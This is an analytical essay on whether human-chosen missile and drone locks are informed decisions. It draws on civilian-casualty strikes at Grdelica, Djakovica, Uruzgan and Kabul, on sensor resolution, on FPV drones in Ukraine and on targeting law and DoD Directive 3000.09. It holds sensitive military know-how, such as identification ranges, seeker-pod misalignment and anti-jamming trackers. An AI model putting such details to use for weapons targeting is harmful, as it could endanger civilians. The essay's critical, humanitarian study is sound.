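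Clark called the bridge "relatively long", which would make aiming at the far end sound reasonably safe, but Wenz put its length at only 50 metres. Five ordinary carriages are more than 100 metres long in total, so a damaged train could easily lie across the whole bridge. A bomb as large as the one used would also endanger people at one end even if it struck the other.

Seeker quality had little to do with this decision. Smoke hid where the train had stopped, but the crew did not need a clear picture to know that a train was on or near the bridge. They could have waited for the smoke to clear or returned to base. If the accounts are right, the operator began the second attack thinking of the bridge as the target and the train as an accident that was over. Better video might have shown him his mistake, but it would have helped only if he was ready to abandon the attack.

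The committee agreed that the information about the first weapon did not justify a criminal investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless in launching the second, but still unanimously recommended against investigating. Amnesty International thought that the crew should have stopped, because they knew the train was there even if smoke concealed its exact position. To justify continuing the attack, NATO would have needed to argue that the bridge had to be destroyed at that particular moment, and it had never done so.

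### Djakovica: tractors from three miles up

Two days later, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles on the roads around Djakovica in Kosovo and killed about 70 to 75 people, most of them refugees. The pilots mainly flew single-seat F-16s and dropped laser-guided bombs. NATO said the pilots had viewed the target with the naked eye from 15,000 feet (4.6 kilometres) or higher.

The pilots understood what they saw at the start of the morning. One watched houses burn in sequence and saw a vehicle drive from one to the next. He concluded that its occupants were setting the fires, and bombed it at about 11.10. In a recorded debriefing published in The Irish Times' *I roll in, put my system on the lead vehicle and execute*, a pilot says he had already seen what looked like a convoy of displaced people on the west side of the town, and had gone north to find out what they were fleeing.

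Another pilot then found a convoy of more than a hundred vehicles leaving Djakovica. Brigadier General Dan Leaf explained the pilot's reasoning at a briefing, extracts of which appeared in The Independent's *War in the Balkans* series. About 20 vehicles at the front had the same shape and colour and kept a set spacing and pace, as military columns do. The pilot discussed them with the crew of a control aircraft, who told him they had just received word that this was a Yugoslav army convoy. His first bomb landed three minutes later. It is unclear where that word came from, and if it was based on what the other pilots had been reporting all morning, it was not an independent check.

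From 4.6 kilometres, a vehicle 2.3 metres high spans less than 2 minutes of arc, and one 5 metres long spans less than 4. Observers at China Lake needed more than 14 minutes of arc to identify vehicles reliably on a screen. At 4.6 kilometres, the pilots could see little besides spacing, speed and colour. Even spacing and a steady speed were not enough to identify the vehicles, because a line of farm tractors on a narrow road has both.

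Leaf played the cockpit videos on a large display and conceded that the vehicles looked like tractors. When he reviewed the tapes with the pilots, they agreed, but insisted that the vehicles had looked military to the naked eye from the air. So the tape showed some of the detail the pilots needed, but they were watching a small screen while flying, and they already had a firm belief about who was burning the villages. The tractors must have been easier to see for Leaf's audience, who had a large screen and had already heard that the victims were refugees.

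At about 12.40 someone raised a doubt, because Serbian forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. The order to suspend attacks came at about 13.00, some 40 minutes after the first bomb was dropped on that convoy. The committee found no recklessness that would support criminal charges, though it thought the crews could have benefited from looking earlier and from a lower altitude. NATO's air commander, General Michael Short, issued guidance telling pilots not to attack military vehicles mixed with civilian ones. That rule reduces the harm from misidentification without requiring pilots to see better, but they still have to notice the civilians.

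### Uruzgan: hours of watching

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a Predator drone was following three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan, near a team of American special forces. Its crew watched the video from the United States, and other analysts watched it from elsewhere. After several hours the ground commander ordered an attack, and helicopters fired missiles at the vehicles. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, all civilians.

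The people watching had plenty of time, but Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that they had used it badly. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*, he wrote that the Predator crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts, whose staff failed to give the ground commander the evidence that the vehicles were no threat.

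The essay *Under Afghan Skies (3)* uses the investigation record to trace the crew's conversation. At first the crew called the people in the picture "individuals", "passengers" and "guys". At 5.34 a.m. the pilot and the camera operator thought they saw one of the men carrying a rifle, and the analysts sent a message about "a possible weapon". The pilot promptly passed the sighting on to the crew of a gunship overhead and to the controller with the ground team. From then on the crew routinely spoke of "military-age males".

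The report was based on a few unclear pixels, and a listener who could not see the video could not judge how unclear they were. The same happens on a smaller scale when a controller tells a pilot that there are tanks on a road. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) adds that drone crews had little experience on the ground in Afghanistan, so they may not have known what ordinary travel there looked like.

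The helicopter crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present, though they had been looking for a much shorter time than the drone crew. The sensor may partly explain the difference. Before dawn the drone crew were presumably using an infrared camera, which does not show colour however long the crew watches. The helicopter crews also had not spent the night talking about the scene, as the drone crew had.

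People watching the video were slow to change their beliefs even after the missiles hit. Several military observers who saw the strike live on the Predator's video at first thought the vehicles had struck a Taliban bomb, according to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*.

### Kabul: eight hours and a laptop bag

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Three days earlier a bomb at the airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence had warned of another attack involving a white Corolla.

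Drone crews had followed Ahmadi for about eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the error to breakdowns in communication and to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Said suggested that acts such as picking up a laptop bag had counted against Ahmadi, according to The Intercept (2021), which also notes that the Corolla is a common car in Afghanistan.

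A longer watch can make such an error worse. Suppose the watchers start with a 10 per cent chance that the driver is an attacker. During the day they see him do ten ordinary things, such as loading the car or stopping at a building, and judge each to be one and a half times as likely from an attacker as from anyone else. If they treat the ten as independent, the odds rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the chance becomes 87 per cent. But if ordinary drivers do these things just as often as attackers do, the right answer is still 10 per cent. Ten observations add nothing when none of them can tell the two apart, and more hours simply provide more of them. (The numbers are invented, and nobody in Kabul is known to have calculated anything of the kind.)

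More detailed video would have helped at one point. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that Said's team found evidence that a child was at the site two minutes before the launch, which the strike team had missed. Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quotes Said's explanation that he had weeks to review the data, while the strike team had hours to review it and decide.

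The team watched the car for hours, which is long by the standards of a missile seeker, but the child was visible for only about two minutes. By then the team had spent all day building a case that the car was a threat. Someone whose only job was to look for civilians might have noticed the child. To reduce such errors, Said recommended new procedures against confirmation bias, a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike, and better sharing of what different people know.

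The Pentagon investigator of the Kabul drone strike found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence by any individual. According to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he instead found "an aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. It is therefore difficult to say how much the video contributed. Without the warning about a Corolla, it seems very unlikely that anyone watching the same video would have judged the driver a target.

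### How often does this happen?

These inquiries don't show how often operators identify targets correctly. Investigators examined the strikes because civilians had died and the deaths had become known. There would probably be no inquiry if an operator recognized a bus and steered the weapon into a field, or mistook an empty truck for a tank and destroyed it. The ICTY's committee reported that it had trouble getting usable information about attacks in which no civilian was killed.

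By NATO's count, its aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 weapons in the Kosovo campaign. Human Rights Watch documented 90 incidents in which the bombing killed civilians, with 488 to 527 deaths in total. That is about one incident for every 116 strike sorties, or one for every 262 weapons. Twelve of the incidents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths.

The figure of one in 262 does not measure how often operators misidentified targets. Many of those weapons had no camera in the nose, and some of the deaths were unrelated to what anyone saw on a screen. At Aleksinac, a bomb aimed at a barracks fell short and killed ten civilians. At the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, where three people died, an intelligence officer had marked the wrong building using a method unsuited to air strikes, and the bomber crew attacked the location they had been given. Conversely, the 90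 incidents leave out every misidentified object with nobody in it.

The committee concluded from the same campaign that aircrew had met their obligation to distinguish military targets from civilians in the vast majority of cases. This may well be true, since most targets were fixed sites that planners had chosen in advance. But the figures do not give even a rough error rate for attacks on vehicles that pilots found and judged from the air, as at Djakovica, because nobody has published how many such attacks there were and what each one hit.

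The same selection affects which causes investigators name. Said found confirmation bias in a strike he already knew was a mistake. Crews who correctly identify a car bomber presumably also interpret ambiguous acts as hostile, but nobody calls it bias when the strike succeeds. Someone would have to review a sample of good strikes in the same way, without knowing the outcomes, to learn how much more common the habit is in bad ones. Haun's visits to six of his own strike sites in Kosovo come closer to this than any official inquiry, though six sites from one pilot are a very small sample.

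Details also tend to come out late, if at all. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that the newspaper obtained 66 redacted pages about the Kabul strike only after a lawsuit, more than a year after the missile hit. Evidence of this quality therefore tends to lag behind the weapons in use. It is also fullest for the strikes that attracted the most attention, which may not be typical of operators' mistakes.

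## Do targeting pods and first-person-view drones solve the problem?

A pilot with a targeting pod can identify a vehicle through the pod's camera instead of the missile's seeker, and sees more detail than early Maverick pilots did. Once the pilot has found the target, the pilot or the aircraft points the seeker at the same place. A first-person-view drone has only a cheap camera in its nose, but its operator can keep watching and steering until just before impact, which gives more time to decide than those pilots had.

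### What a pod adds

A missile's camera is destroyed the first time it is used, which limits what anyone will spend on it. At the end of 1982, the US Air Force expected to pay about $96,000 for a whole infrared Maverick missile, according to GAO. Two decades later, the Navy expected its new targeting pods to cost about $3.1 million each, according to *Options for Acquisition of the Advanced Targeting Pod* by Morrow (2001), who chaired a panel that advised the Pentagon on replacing its older pods.

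Early infrared imagers swept a single row of detectors across the scene, so each detector looked at any one point for about a hundredth of the time. By 2001 manufacturers could make a grid of about 500 by 500 detectors that watched the whole scene at once. Morrow's panel saw video from the Navy's new pod beside video from LANTIRN, the Air Force pod of the 1980s. The new picture had ten times as many pixels, and the panel found the improvement immediately obvious. The Navy's pod could tell targets apart from about twice as far away as LANTIRN. (The ranges themselves are secret.)

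With the same lens, ten times the pixels would put about 3.2 times as many lines on a vehicle, so a doubling of range is less than expected from the pixel count. Haze, blur or a wider view may explain the difference.

The services wanted sharper pods because air defences had forced their aircraft to fly two to four times higher and further away. With a pod that doubles the range, a pilot twice as far away gets the same picture as before, and one four times as far away gets a worse picture. As with the B model Maverick's longer lens, the pilot is safer but doesn't necessarily know more about the target.

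Official documents give few figures for current pods. The U.S. Air Force's *Sniper Pod* mentions a high-resolution infrared camera and high-definition television but gives no pixel count. The Air Force's *LITENING Advance Targeting* describes another pod's wide view for searching and narrow view for targeting, also without numbers. A trade article, Global Military Communications' *LITENING at 20* (2019), reports that the first LITENING pods had 256-pixel infrared sensors and that later ones have four times that resolution, which probably means about 1,024 pixels in each direction.

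With 1,024 lines and a 1.5-degree view, an observer would have an even chance of identifying a vehicle at about 7 kilometres, compared with 3.3 kilometres for the 485-line picture in the earlier examples. The 1.5-degree view is the infrared Maverick's narrow setting, used here only for comparison. The Debrief's *U.S. Air Force Prepares to Unleash LITENING* reports the maker's claim that a newer LITENING model has colour video and a larger aperture for identification at longer range. In daylight, colour might show details that infrared doesn't, such as the bright clothing that stopped the helicopter crews in Uruzgan.

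The Sniper fact sheet lists "positive identification" as the pod's primary function. A sharp picture helps with that, but it can't show who owns a tank.

### Locking the vehicle the pilot identified

If a pilot identifies a tank with such a pod at seven kilometres and then points an infrared Maverick at it, the tank covers only six of the 485 lines in the missile's 1.5-degree view. By Johnson's figures, the pilot would have about a one-in-ten chance of identifying the tank's type from that picture and less than a one-in-three chance of recognising its class. The picture is too coarse to confirm the identification, so the pilot has to trust that the crosshairs are on the same vehicle.

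If the pod and the seeker are misaligned by a tenth of a degree, the crosshairs land 12 metres to one side at that distance. In a column with 50-metre gaps, they would land on empty road, and the pilot would probably notice. If vehicles are parked 12 metres apart, the crosshairs would land on the next vehicle, which may look much the same at six lines.

In the infrared Maverick tests of 1981 and 1982, aircrew aligned the missiles with the pods before takeoff. According to GAO, Air Force testers warned that aircrew could not do this with protective covers over the missiles' noses, and that the remaining misalignment could put the target outside the seeker's view.

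The LANTIRN pod contained a device for matching the two automatically. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) calls it a "missile boresight correlator" and says that it locked infrared Mavericks onto targets. Broadly, a correlator compares two pictures and looks for the alignment where they match best. A road junction or an oddly shaped wood makes the right alignment easy to find. A row of similar, evenly spaced vehicles on a plain background makes it harder, because shifting one picture by a whole vehicle gives almost as good a match.

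Pilots can make the same comparison by eye. At seven kilometres the seeker's view is about 180 metres wide, so a pilot might look for the third vehicle from the left, just past the bend. This works if enough of the group is in view and the vehicles haven't moved. The two pictures may also look different. The Maverick testers warned that carrying television and infrared missiles together could confuse aircrew in combat because the cockpit displays differed. Comparing a pod's colour picture with a seeker's infrared one is presumably no easier.

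The effect of a mismatch depends on the neighbouring vehicles. Suppose pilots correctly identify 100 tanks with a pod, but in ten cases the seeker locks onto a neighbouring vehicle instead. In a column made up entirely of tanks, all 100 missiles still fly at tanks. If half the neighbouring vehicles are tractors full of refugees, about five missiles fly at refugees, even though the pilots identified every tank correctly.

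Laser-guided weapons largely avoid this. The pod shines a laser at the object in its own crosshairs and the weapon homes on the reflection, so it hits the object the crew identified if they keep the spot on it. They can also move the spot away if they notice a mistake in time. But they have to keep the target in view until impact, whereas a Maverick pilot can turn away after launch. The beam must also stay steady, and Morrow's panel said that jitter had to fall by a factor of two to four for the longer ranges.

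### What the tests of pods left out

The public evidence on how often the pod and the seeker are pointed at different vehicles is poor. In one part of the 1981–82 tests, an F-111F found two convoys with its Pave Tack pod, simulated an attack and passed the target's location to an F-16, which then tried to attack the same group of vehicles. The F-111F and F-16 missions were both among the four sets of missions with the lowest rates of valid launches. The public report doesn't give the number of failures caused by locking onto the wrong vehicle.

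Pods and other aids also extended the range at which aircrew found the target area more than the range at which the missile could lock on. The testers attributed this difference to poor forecasts of lock-on range. A pilot who identifies something from further away has to keep track of it until the missile can lock on.

The LANTIRN pod's 1987 tests were easier than combat because the tanks stood still in a line and there were no decoys, which the Air Force expected Soviet forces to use. In a separate trial of countermeasures, pilots could not find a column of diesel-engined M-60 tanks, so the testers added some hotter, petrol-engined M-47s. GAO says the pod tests concentrated on delivering weapons rather than on how the pod and the weapons would perform together in a specific operation. The tests therefore provide little evidence about mixed traffic, where a mismatch does the most harm.

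### A picture that sharpens until the last second

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, defines first-person-view drones as small, cheap, short-range aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from an onboard camera. Most carry an explosive charge and fly into the target. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million of them a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

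A drone pilot needs a wide view to steer by, and a wide view spreads the lines thinly. Take a camera with 485 displayed lines and a 90-degree view, on a drone closing at 20 metres a second on a vehicle 2.3 metres high. These numbers are only illustrative, but with Johnson's thresholds they give:

| Distance | Time to impact | Lines on the vehicle | Chance of judging its class | Chance of naming its type |
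|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 15 s | 1.9 | 2% | under 1% |
| 100 m | 5 s | 5.6 | 24% | 8% |
| 44 m | 2.2 s | 12.7 | 85% | 49% |
| 20 m | 1 s | 27.9 | over 99% | 96% |

The last row is better than almost anything a Maverick pilot could get, but it comes one second before impact. The percentages also assume unlimited time to look, whereas the aircrew at China Lake needed about four seconds for each new picture.

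The wide view reduces the soda-straw problem. At 100 metres the picture shows about 200 metres of ground, so it would include a bus approaching from the side. But a bystander half a metre wide would not cover two lines until about 60 metres, three seconds before impact.

The operator of a first-person-view drone can't slow down for a better look. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) describes a former Slovak officer's six months in a Ukrainian drone team in the Donbas. Jajcay says that these drones grew out of racing toys and cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger over a target. Even experienced operators routinely missed their targets or hit trees and power lines. The drones had no compass or satellite navigation, and the operators' goggles showed only the drone's video, so operators relied on knowing the ground and on a navigator's spoken directions.

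The navigator usually had the drone's video as well as pictures from the reconnaissance aircraft that were tracking the target. The extra pictures help, but they create the same problem as the pod. One camera identifies the target, another guides the weapon, and two people have to agree by voice that they are looking at the same trench or vehicle.

Reconnaissance video also has limits. RealClearWire's *My Lessons Learned from the Ukraine War* (2024) says that commercial drones can rarely fly below 100 metres and that, at realistic distances by day, their operators can usually see soldiers only when the soldiers move. Using more drones gives operators more views of a target, though these views aren't always independent. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier describes three drones circling while another attacked.

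### What a poor link does to the operator

The radio link tends to fail just as the picture improves. Jajcay explains that the operator may be up to ten kilometres away, and that hills, buildings and other obstacles block the signal when the drone descends. Some operators responded by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting inertia carry it the rest of the way. Most of the drones sent analogue video on crowded frequencies, where another drone on the same channel could ruin the picture or cause a crash.

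The US Army faced a similar problem around 1980 with the Aquila, a reconnaissance drone whose video an enemy might jam. A link that carries less data is easier to protect, so engineers considered sending fewer frames, fewer lines or a more compressed picture. *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (Hershberger and Farnochi, 1981) reviewed 19 reports on how people performed with such pictures.

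Three studies found no real loss in target recognition at about one frame a second, and one of them found none even at one frame every four seconds, apart from the wait for the first picture. That makes sense, because a still photograph of a tank shows its shape as well as a film does.

Pointing the camera was much harder. In one simulation, operators had to centre a tank that was drifting across the screen. This took 16 seconds at 30 frames a second and 61 seconds at just under one frame a second. The average error rose from 0.8 to about 4.5 milliradians. At three kilometres, that is an increase from 2.5 metres to 13, enough to put the crosshairs on a neighbouring vehicle.

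When the frame rate is low, an operator moves the control, sees nothing happen, pushes further and then overshoots. At one frame every eight seconds, operators often lost the target. They succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts with one ordinary control and 21 per cent with another.

Controls that compensated for the delay removed most of the difficulty. One of them froze the picture while the operator placed a cursor on the target. This worked at one frame every four seconds, but with fixed targets such as bridges and refineries. A truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 60 metres between frames at that rate, so even a precisely placed cursor could mark a spot the truck had already left.

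Compression mattered less until it became severe. In one study, observers needed six lines on a vehicle to recognise it half the time with the full picture, and eight with about a quarter of the data, which shortens the range by a quarter. Random errors in one bit out of a hundred did not affect recognition. The choice of what to cut could matter more than the amount of data removed. A low-resolution picture with light compression was far better than a high-resolution one with heavy compression, even though it used half as much data.

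The Aquila's designers also planned to send only the middle of the picture when jamming was heavy. At two kilometres, the drone's narrowest view was about 50 metres across. Cutting that width to an eighth left 6.3 metres, less than the length of a large vehicle. Hershberger and Farnochi found no research on how this cropping affected operators.

Analogue video breaks up differently from the Aquila's digital video, so the exact thresholds don't apply to the drones in Ukraine, but the difference between recognising and pointing probably does. A first-person-view operator steers the aircraft by its video, so a link good enough for recognising a truck may be too poor for hitting it or turning away from it.

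### Locking before the link fails

If jamming ruins the video in the last few seconds of flight, a tracker can guide the drone without the link towards an object the operator marked while the picture was still usable. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that Russia and Ukraine were both developing drones with AI to get round jamming and reduce human limitations in target identification. Neither had used them at scale by early June 2025.

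A lock of this kind may well improve the chance of hitting the marked object, but it doesn't help the operator identify it. When the link fails, the drone in effect becomes a launch-and-leave weapon. If the drone in the table loses its link 100 metres out, the operator's last useful picture has fewer than six lines on the vehicle, and no one sees the sharper pictures from the final five seconds. If the link fails at 300 metres, the operator has locked onto something that covers about two lines, much as with the A model Maverick at its practical lock-on range.

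An operator who can cancel the lock can still intervene until the link is lost. One who locks at 300 metres and keeps the picture until 40 metres can still see that the supposed tank is a tractor and turn the drone away, if there is time. Even without a tracker, nobody can intervene while inertia carries a drone over the last few metres. A tracker can make that stretch much longer, which gives a passing car or a moving person more time to get in the way. The tracker may also slip onto another object while nobody is watching.

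Software that recognises types of object might reject a bush that a simple contrast tracker would accept. But if it chose a target at the same distance, it would have only the same few lines of video to work from. Operators also tend to check an aid less when it has usually been right.

A fibre-optic cable is a more direct remedy, because jamming can't interrupt it and the operator can see the target until impact. A drone on a cable can also land beside a road and wait for hours, giving its operator far more time to watch. But Jajcay, who had not used these drones, says they can't really circle a target or double back without tangling the cable. The operator may therefore not be able to fly around a vehicle to see its other side.

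### Mistaken hits in Ukraine

Jajcay kept statistics on his team's sorties. In 43 per cent, the drone reached the target, the operator identified it correctly, and the drone hit it and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent. Jamming by the team's own side accounted for about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones for at least another 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent, the drone hit the target but failed to explode.

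Those figures leave about 10 per cent for everything else, including flat batteries, crashes, misses and attacks on the wrong object. If the categories don't overlap, misidentification accounted for at most one sortie in ten and probably for much less. This is only partly reassuring, because the team could count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The vast majority of its targets had also already been hit by a mortar or another drone, so the operators were mostly finishing off targets that others had found and identified.

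Most reports of friendly fire involve people who were hard to tell apart. Ukrinform's *Russian assault units increasingly hit by friendly fire near Pokrovsk* says Russian drone operators frequently mistook their own assault troops for the enemy because the troops wore no identifying marks. It puts the losses in the dozens and also blames haste, poor training and bad coordination. The number should be treated with caution because the claim comes from ATESH, a partisan group working against Russia, and Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency. But the explanation is plausible, and a sharper camera would not have helped much if the two sides looked alike.

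Anti-drone crews have the same trouble. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist, says the crews sometimes shoot down their own side's drones because they have so little time to identify them, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. He adds that pilots often hesitate to attack an aircraft they don't recognise. By contrast, Jajcay says infantry with portable jammers switched their jammers on when they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was.

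None of this gives an error rate. Ukraine's forces used more than 200,000 drones of all kinds a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. If one in a thousand had hit the wrong target, that would still be 200 mistakes a month, and outsiders would probably hear of very few.

It can also be hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate attack. ASIS International's *Short Range, High Impact* describes how a first-person-view drone destroyed a white van with a Red Cross logo at Vilniansk on the morning of 20 July 2026, shortly after its crew had got out to give first aid. With the camera in the table, an emblem one metre high would not cover eight lines until the drone was about 30 metres away, a second and a half before impact. An operator could have missed it, or seen it too late to turn away. But the Institute for the Study of War treats Russian first-person-view strikes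 on civilians as intentional, and an operator who meant to hit the van could have done so with the same picture.

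## Is a lock chosen by a human an informed choice?

A lock-on command shows that a person picked the object, but not how much that person knew about it. "Informed" could mean at least four things:

- The operator can tell the intended target from whatever else it might realistically be.
- The operator sees, or otherwise knows, enough about what is around the target.
- The operator has time to decline after seeing the picture, and a way to do it.
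- The operator knows how unsure the judgement is.

None of these tests requires certainty. A pilot who fails the others can partly make up for it by recognising their own doubt, because a pilot who realises they can see only a blob can hold fire or ask someone. The aircrew in the ship experiment mostly held back when the picture was poor, but when they did commit to an identification, they were right only half the time.

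### A bridge, a column and one vehicle in traffic

How a lock does on these tests depends heavily on the target. Here are three cases, assuming a 485-line picture and a missile that the operator cannot redirect after launch:

| | Briefed bridge | Tank column, 8 km away | One vehicle in mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tell it from the alternatives | Nearly always | Only with outside information | Often not |
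| Knows the surroundings | Not for fast traffic | Partly | Rarely |
| Has time to decline | Usually | Yes, by flying closer | A few seconds |
| Knows how unsure the judgement is | About the bridge, yes | Depends on the briefing | Poorly |

Suppose the pilot is eight kilometres from the bridge and has a photograph of it and its coordinates. A 2.5-degree view is about 350 metres wide at that distance, so the bridge fills much of the picture, and any similar bridge is probably far outside it. The pilot can easily pick the right bridge but can't see whether it is worth destroying, which planners have to judge beforehand. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross in future, but whose loss might not hinder them much.

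The pilot's choice is least informed about who will be on the bridge when the missile arrives. A deck that is empty at lock-on may not stay empty, because a train can come from outside the picture before impact, as at Grdelica. The pilot may be rightly sure that the target is the bridge and then feel just as sure about who will be on it, even though the picture shows very little about that.

In a 1.5-degree view, each vehicle in the column covers about five lines, which gives the pilot roughly a one-in-five chance of recognising its class. The choice of vehicle hardly matters if the briefing is right that they are all enemy tanks, but if it is wrong, the pilot probably won't be able to tell from five lines. Flying on until the column is 3.3 kilometres away would give the pilot an even chance of naming the type, but it would take about 23 seconds at 200 metres a second and bring the aircraft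 much closer to the column's guns. The pilot could also better judge how far to trust the briefing if it said what was seen, how and when, such as "a drone saw tracked vehicles here an hour ago", rather than just "tanks".

The single vehicle is the hardest case, because it could be confused with any lorry, tractor or bus on the road. At 3.3 kilometres the 1.5-degree view reaches only 43 metres to either side, and passengers inside the vehicle may never be visible. The lock could still be well informed if somebody saw the vehicle do something unmistakable, such as launch a rocket, and then kept it in view without a break, because the operator would not have to judge it by its appearance. But if the vehicle spends a minute under trees among similar ones, the people watching no longer know which one they were following, though they may feel just as sure.

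### The duty to verify

The main legal rule is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object.

*Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) explains that the duty to verify targets concerns effort, not results, so an honest mistake after proper checks does not breach it. Quéguiner was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war. States do not have to own the most sophisticated sensors, but they must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them. In case of doubt, they must get more information before attacking, because bombing on mere suspicion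 violates the law.

The same seeker picture could therefore be good enough in one aircraft and not in another. A pilot who ignores a working targeting pod and locks from a five-line picture has probably not done everything feasible, but an F-4 crew in 1972 with only their eyes and the missile's television might have.

Quéguiner's account also covers most of the four tests. Attackers must gather information about the target's immediate surroundings so they can weigh the likely harm to civilians. If time passes between the decision and the attack, they must update what they know. He accepts that targets which appear suddenly call for a faster analysis, using criteria set in advance, but says the procedure must still leave room for precautions. According to Human Rights Watch research he cites, estimates of civilian harm in the 2003 Iraq war worked rather well for targets planned in advance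 and much less well for sudden ones.

Quéguiner gives an example from the same war, in which US forces attacked buildings on evidence that an enemy leader was inside, without firm knowledge of who was there. He thinks this is hard to reconcile with the law, because attacking a particular person requires knowing that the person is the right one. Similarly, in the bridge case, knowing the place did not mean knowing who was on it.

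Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The ICRC lists this rule as customary law too, which generally binds states that never joined the Protocol. The operator of a launch-and-leave missile can't cancel the attack after firing. This doesn't make the missile unlawful, since nobody can call back an artillery shell either, but all the checking has to happen before launch.

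The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and sets a similar presumption for objects normally in civilian use, such as houses. Taken literally, this would forbid attacks whenever any doubt remained. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt. They ask, for instance, how sure an attacker using an infrared sensor is that the image shows a military vehicle and not a civilian one. They deliberately set no threshold for acceptable doubt and leave the judgement to a reasonable commander in the circumstances.

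### "Reasonable certainty" in US practice

The United States has not joined the Protocol, though according to Schmitt and Schauss it generally accepts these provisions as customary law. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire, put the duty into terms soldiers can apply. The card that American ground troops carried in Iraq in 2003 required positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty, before firing. Troops who lacked that certainty had to contact the next higher commander.

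A soldier at a checkpoint can sensibly refer the decision to a superior, but a pilot four seconds from launch would have to break off and make another pass to do so.

The standard sets no numerical threshold. A pilot who classifies nine in ten vehicles correctly might well feel reasonably certain about each one, even if so many of the vehicles on the road are harmless that half the "hostile" calls are wrong.

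The standard also depends on the circumstances. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war, which Schmitt and Schauss quote, accepts that combatants often have to act on information so limited that the same action would be unreasonable outside war. This is fair to a pilot under fire, but it may loosen the standard in the conditions where pilots are worst at identifying targets.

An operator can also be certain that a target fits a category that is itself too broad. A post on the ICRC's law blog argues that the United States has often taken considerable precautions and then undercut them with broad definitions of a lawful target. In Uruzgan, "military-age males" was such a category. Sharper video would have let the crew apply it more accurately, but that would not have helped the men in the vehicles.

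### How Directive 3000.09 classes these weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on weapons that carry out part of an attack on their own. It classifies them by whether a human or the weapon selects the target.

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". A Maverick missile is clearly semi-autonomous because the pilot picks one object and the tracker follows it. The directive also puts "fire and forget" missiles in this class, including those that lock on after launch, as long as crews use tactics that make it likely the seeker will find only the selected targets.

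The classification matters because most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this approval, but they still need legal reviews and realistic testing. The directive does not cover weapons that the operator guides by hand, and gives laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples. It presumably does not cover a simple first-person-view drone either. Adding a tracker that takes over when the link fails probably makes the drone semi-autonomous, and adding software that picks a different vehicle by itself would make it autonomous.

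Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the US does not require a human "in the loop", though officials and commentators often say it does. The US directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon that selects its own targets can meet that requirement.

The directive requires controls that trained operators readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions". These requirements cover information about the weapon, but the directive sets no minimum for how well the operator must be able to see the target. An early Maverick cockpit might have met the requirements even when a tank appeared only two lines high on the display, because the pilot could tell whether the missile had locked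 and how to release it.

Two of the directive's definitions leave unclear whether an operator must know what a target is. "Target selection" is the identification of a target for engagement, but identification here seems to mean picking something out, not knowing what it is. An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not intend to be a target. Suppose a pilot locks onto a tractor, believing it is a tank, and the missile hits it. On a narrow reading, this engagement was intended because the pilot meant to hit that object. It is more sensible to call it unintended, since the pilot did not mean to hit a tractor, and the directive does count human error as a possible cause of failure. But an engineer testing the weapon could easily adopt the narrow reading.

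The definition of a "specific target group" is hard to apply to the tank column. It covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be anywhere within ten kilometres of where it started, an area of over 300 square kilometres that may contain other people's vehicles too.

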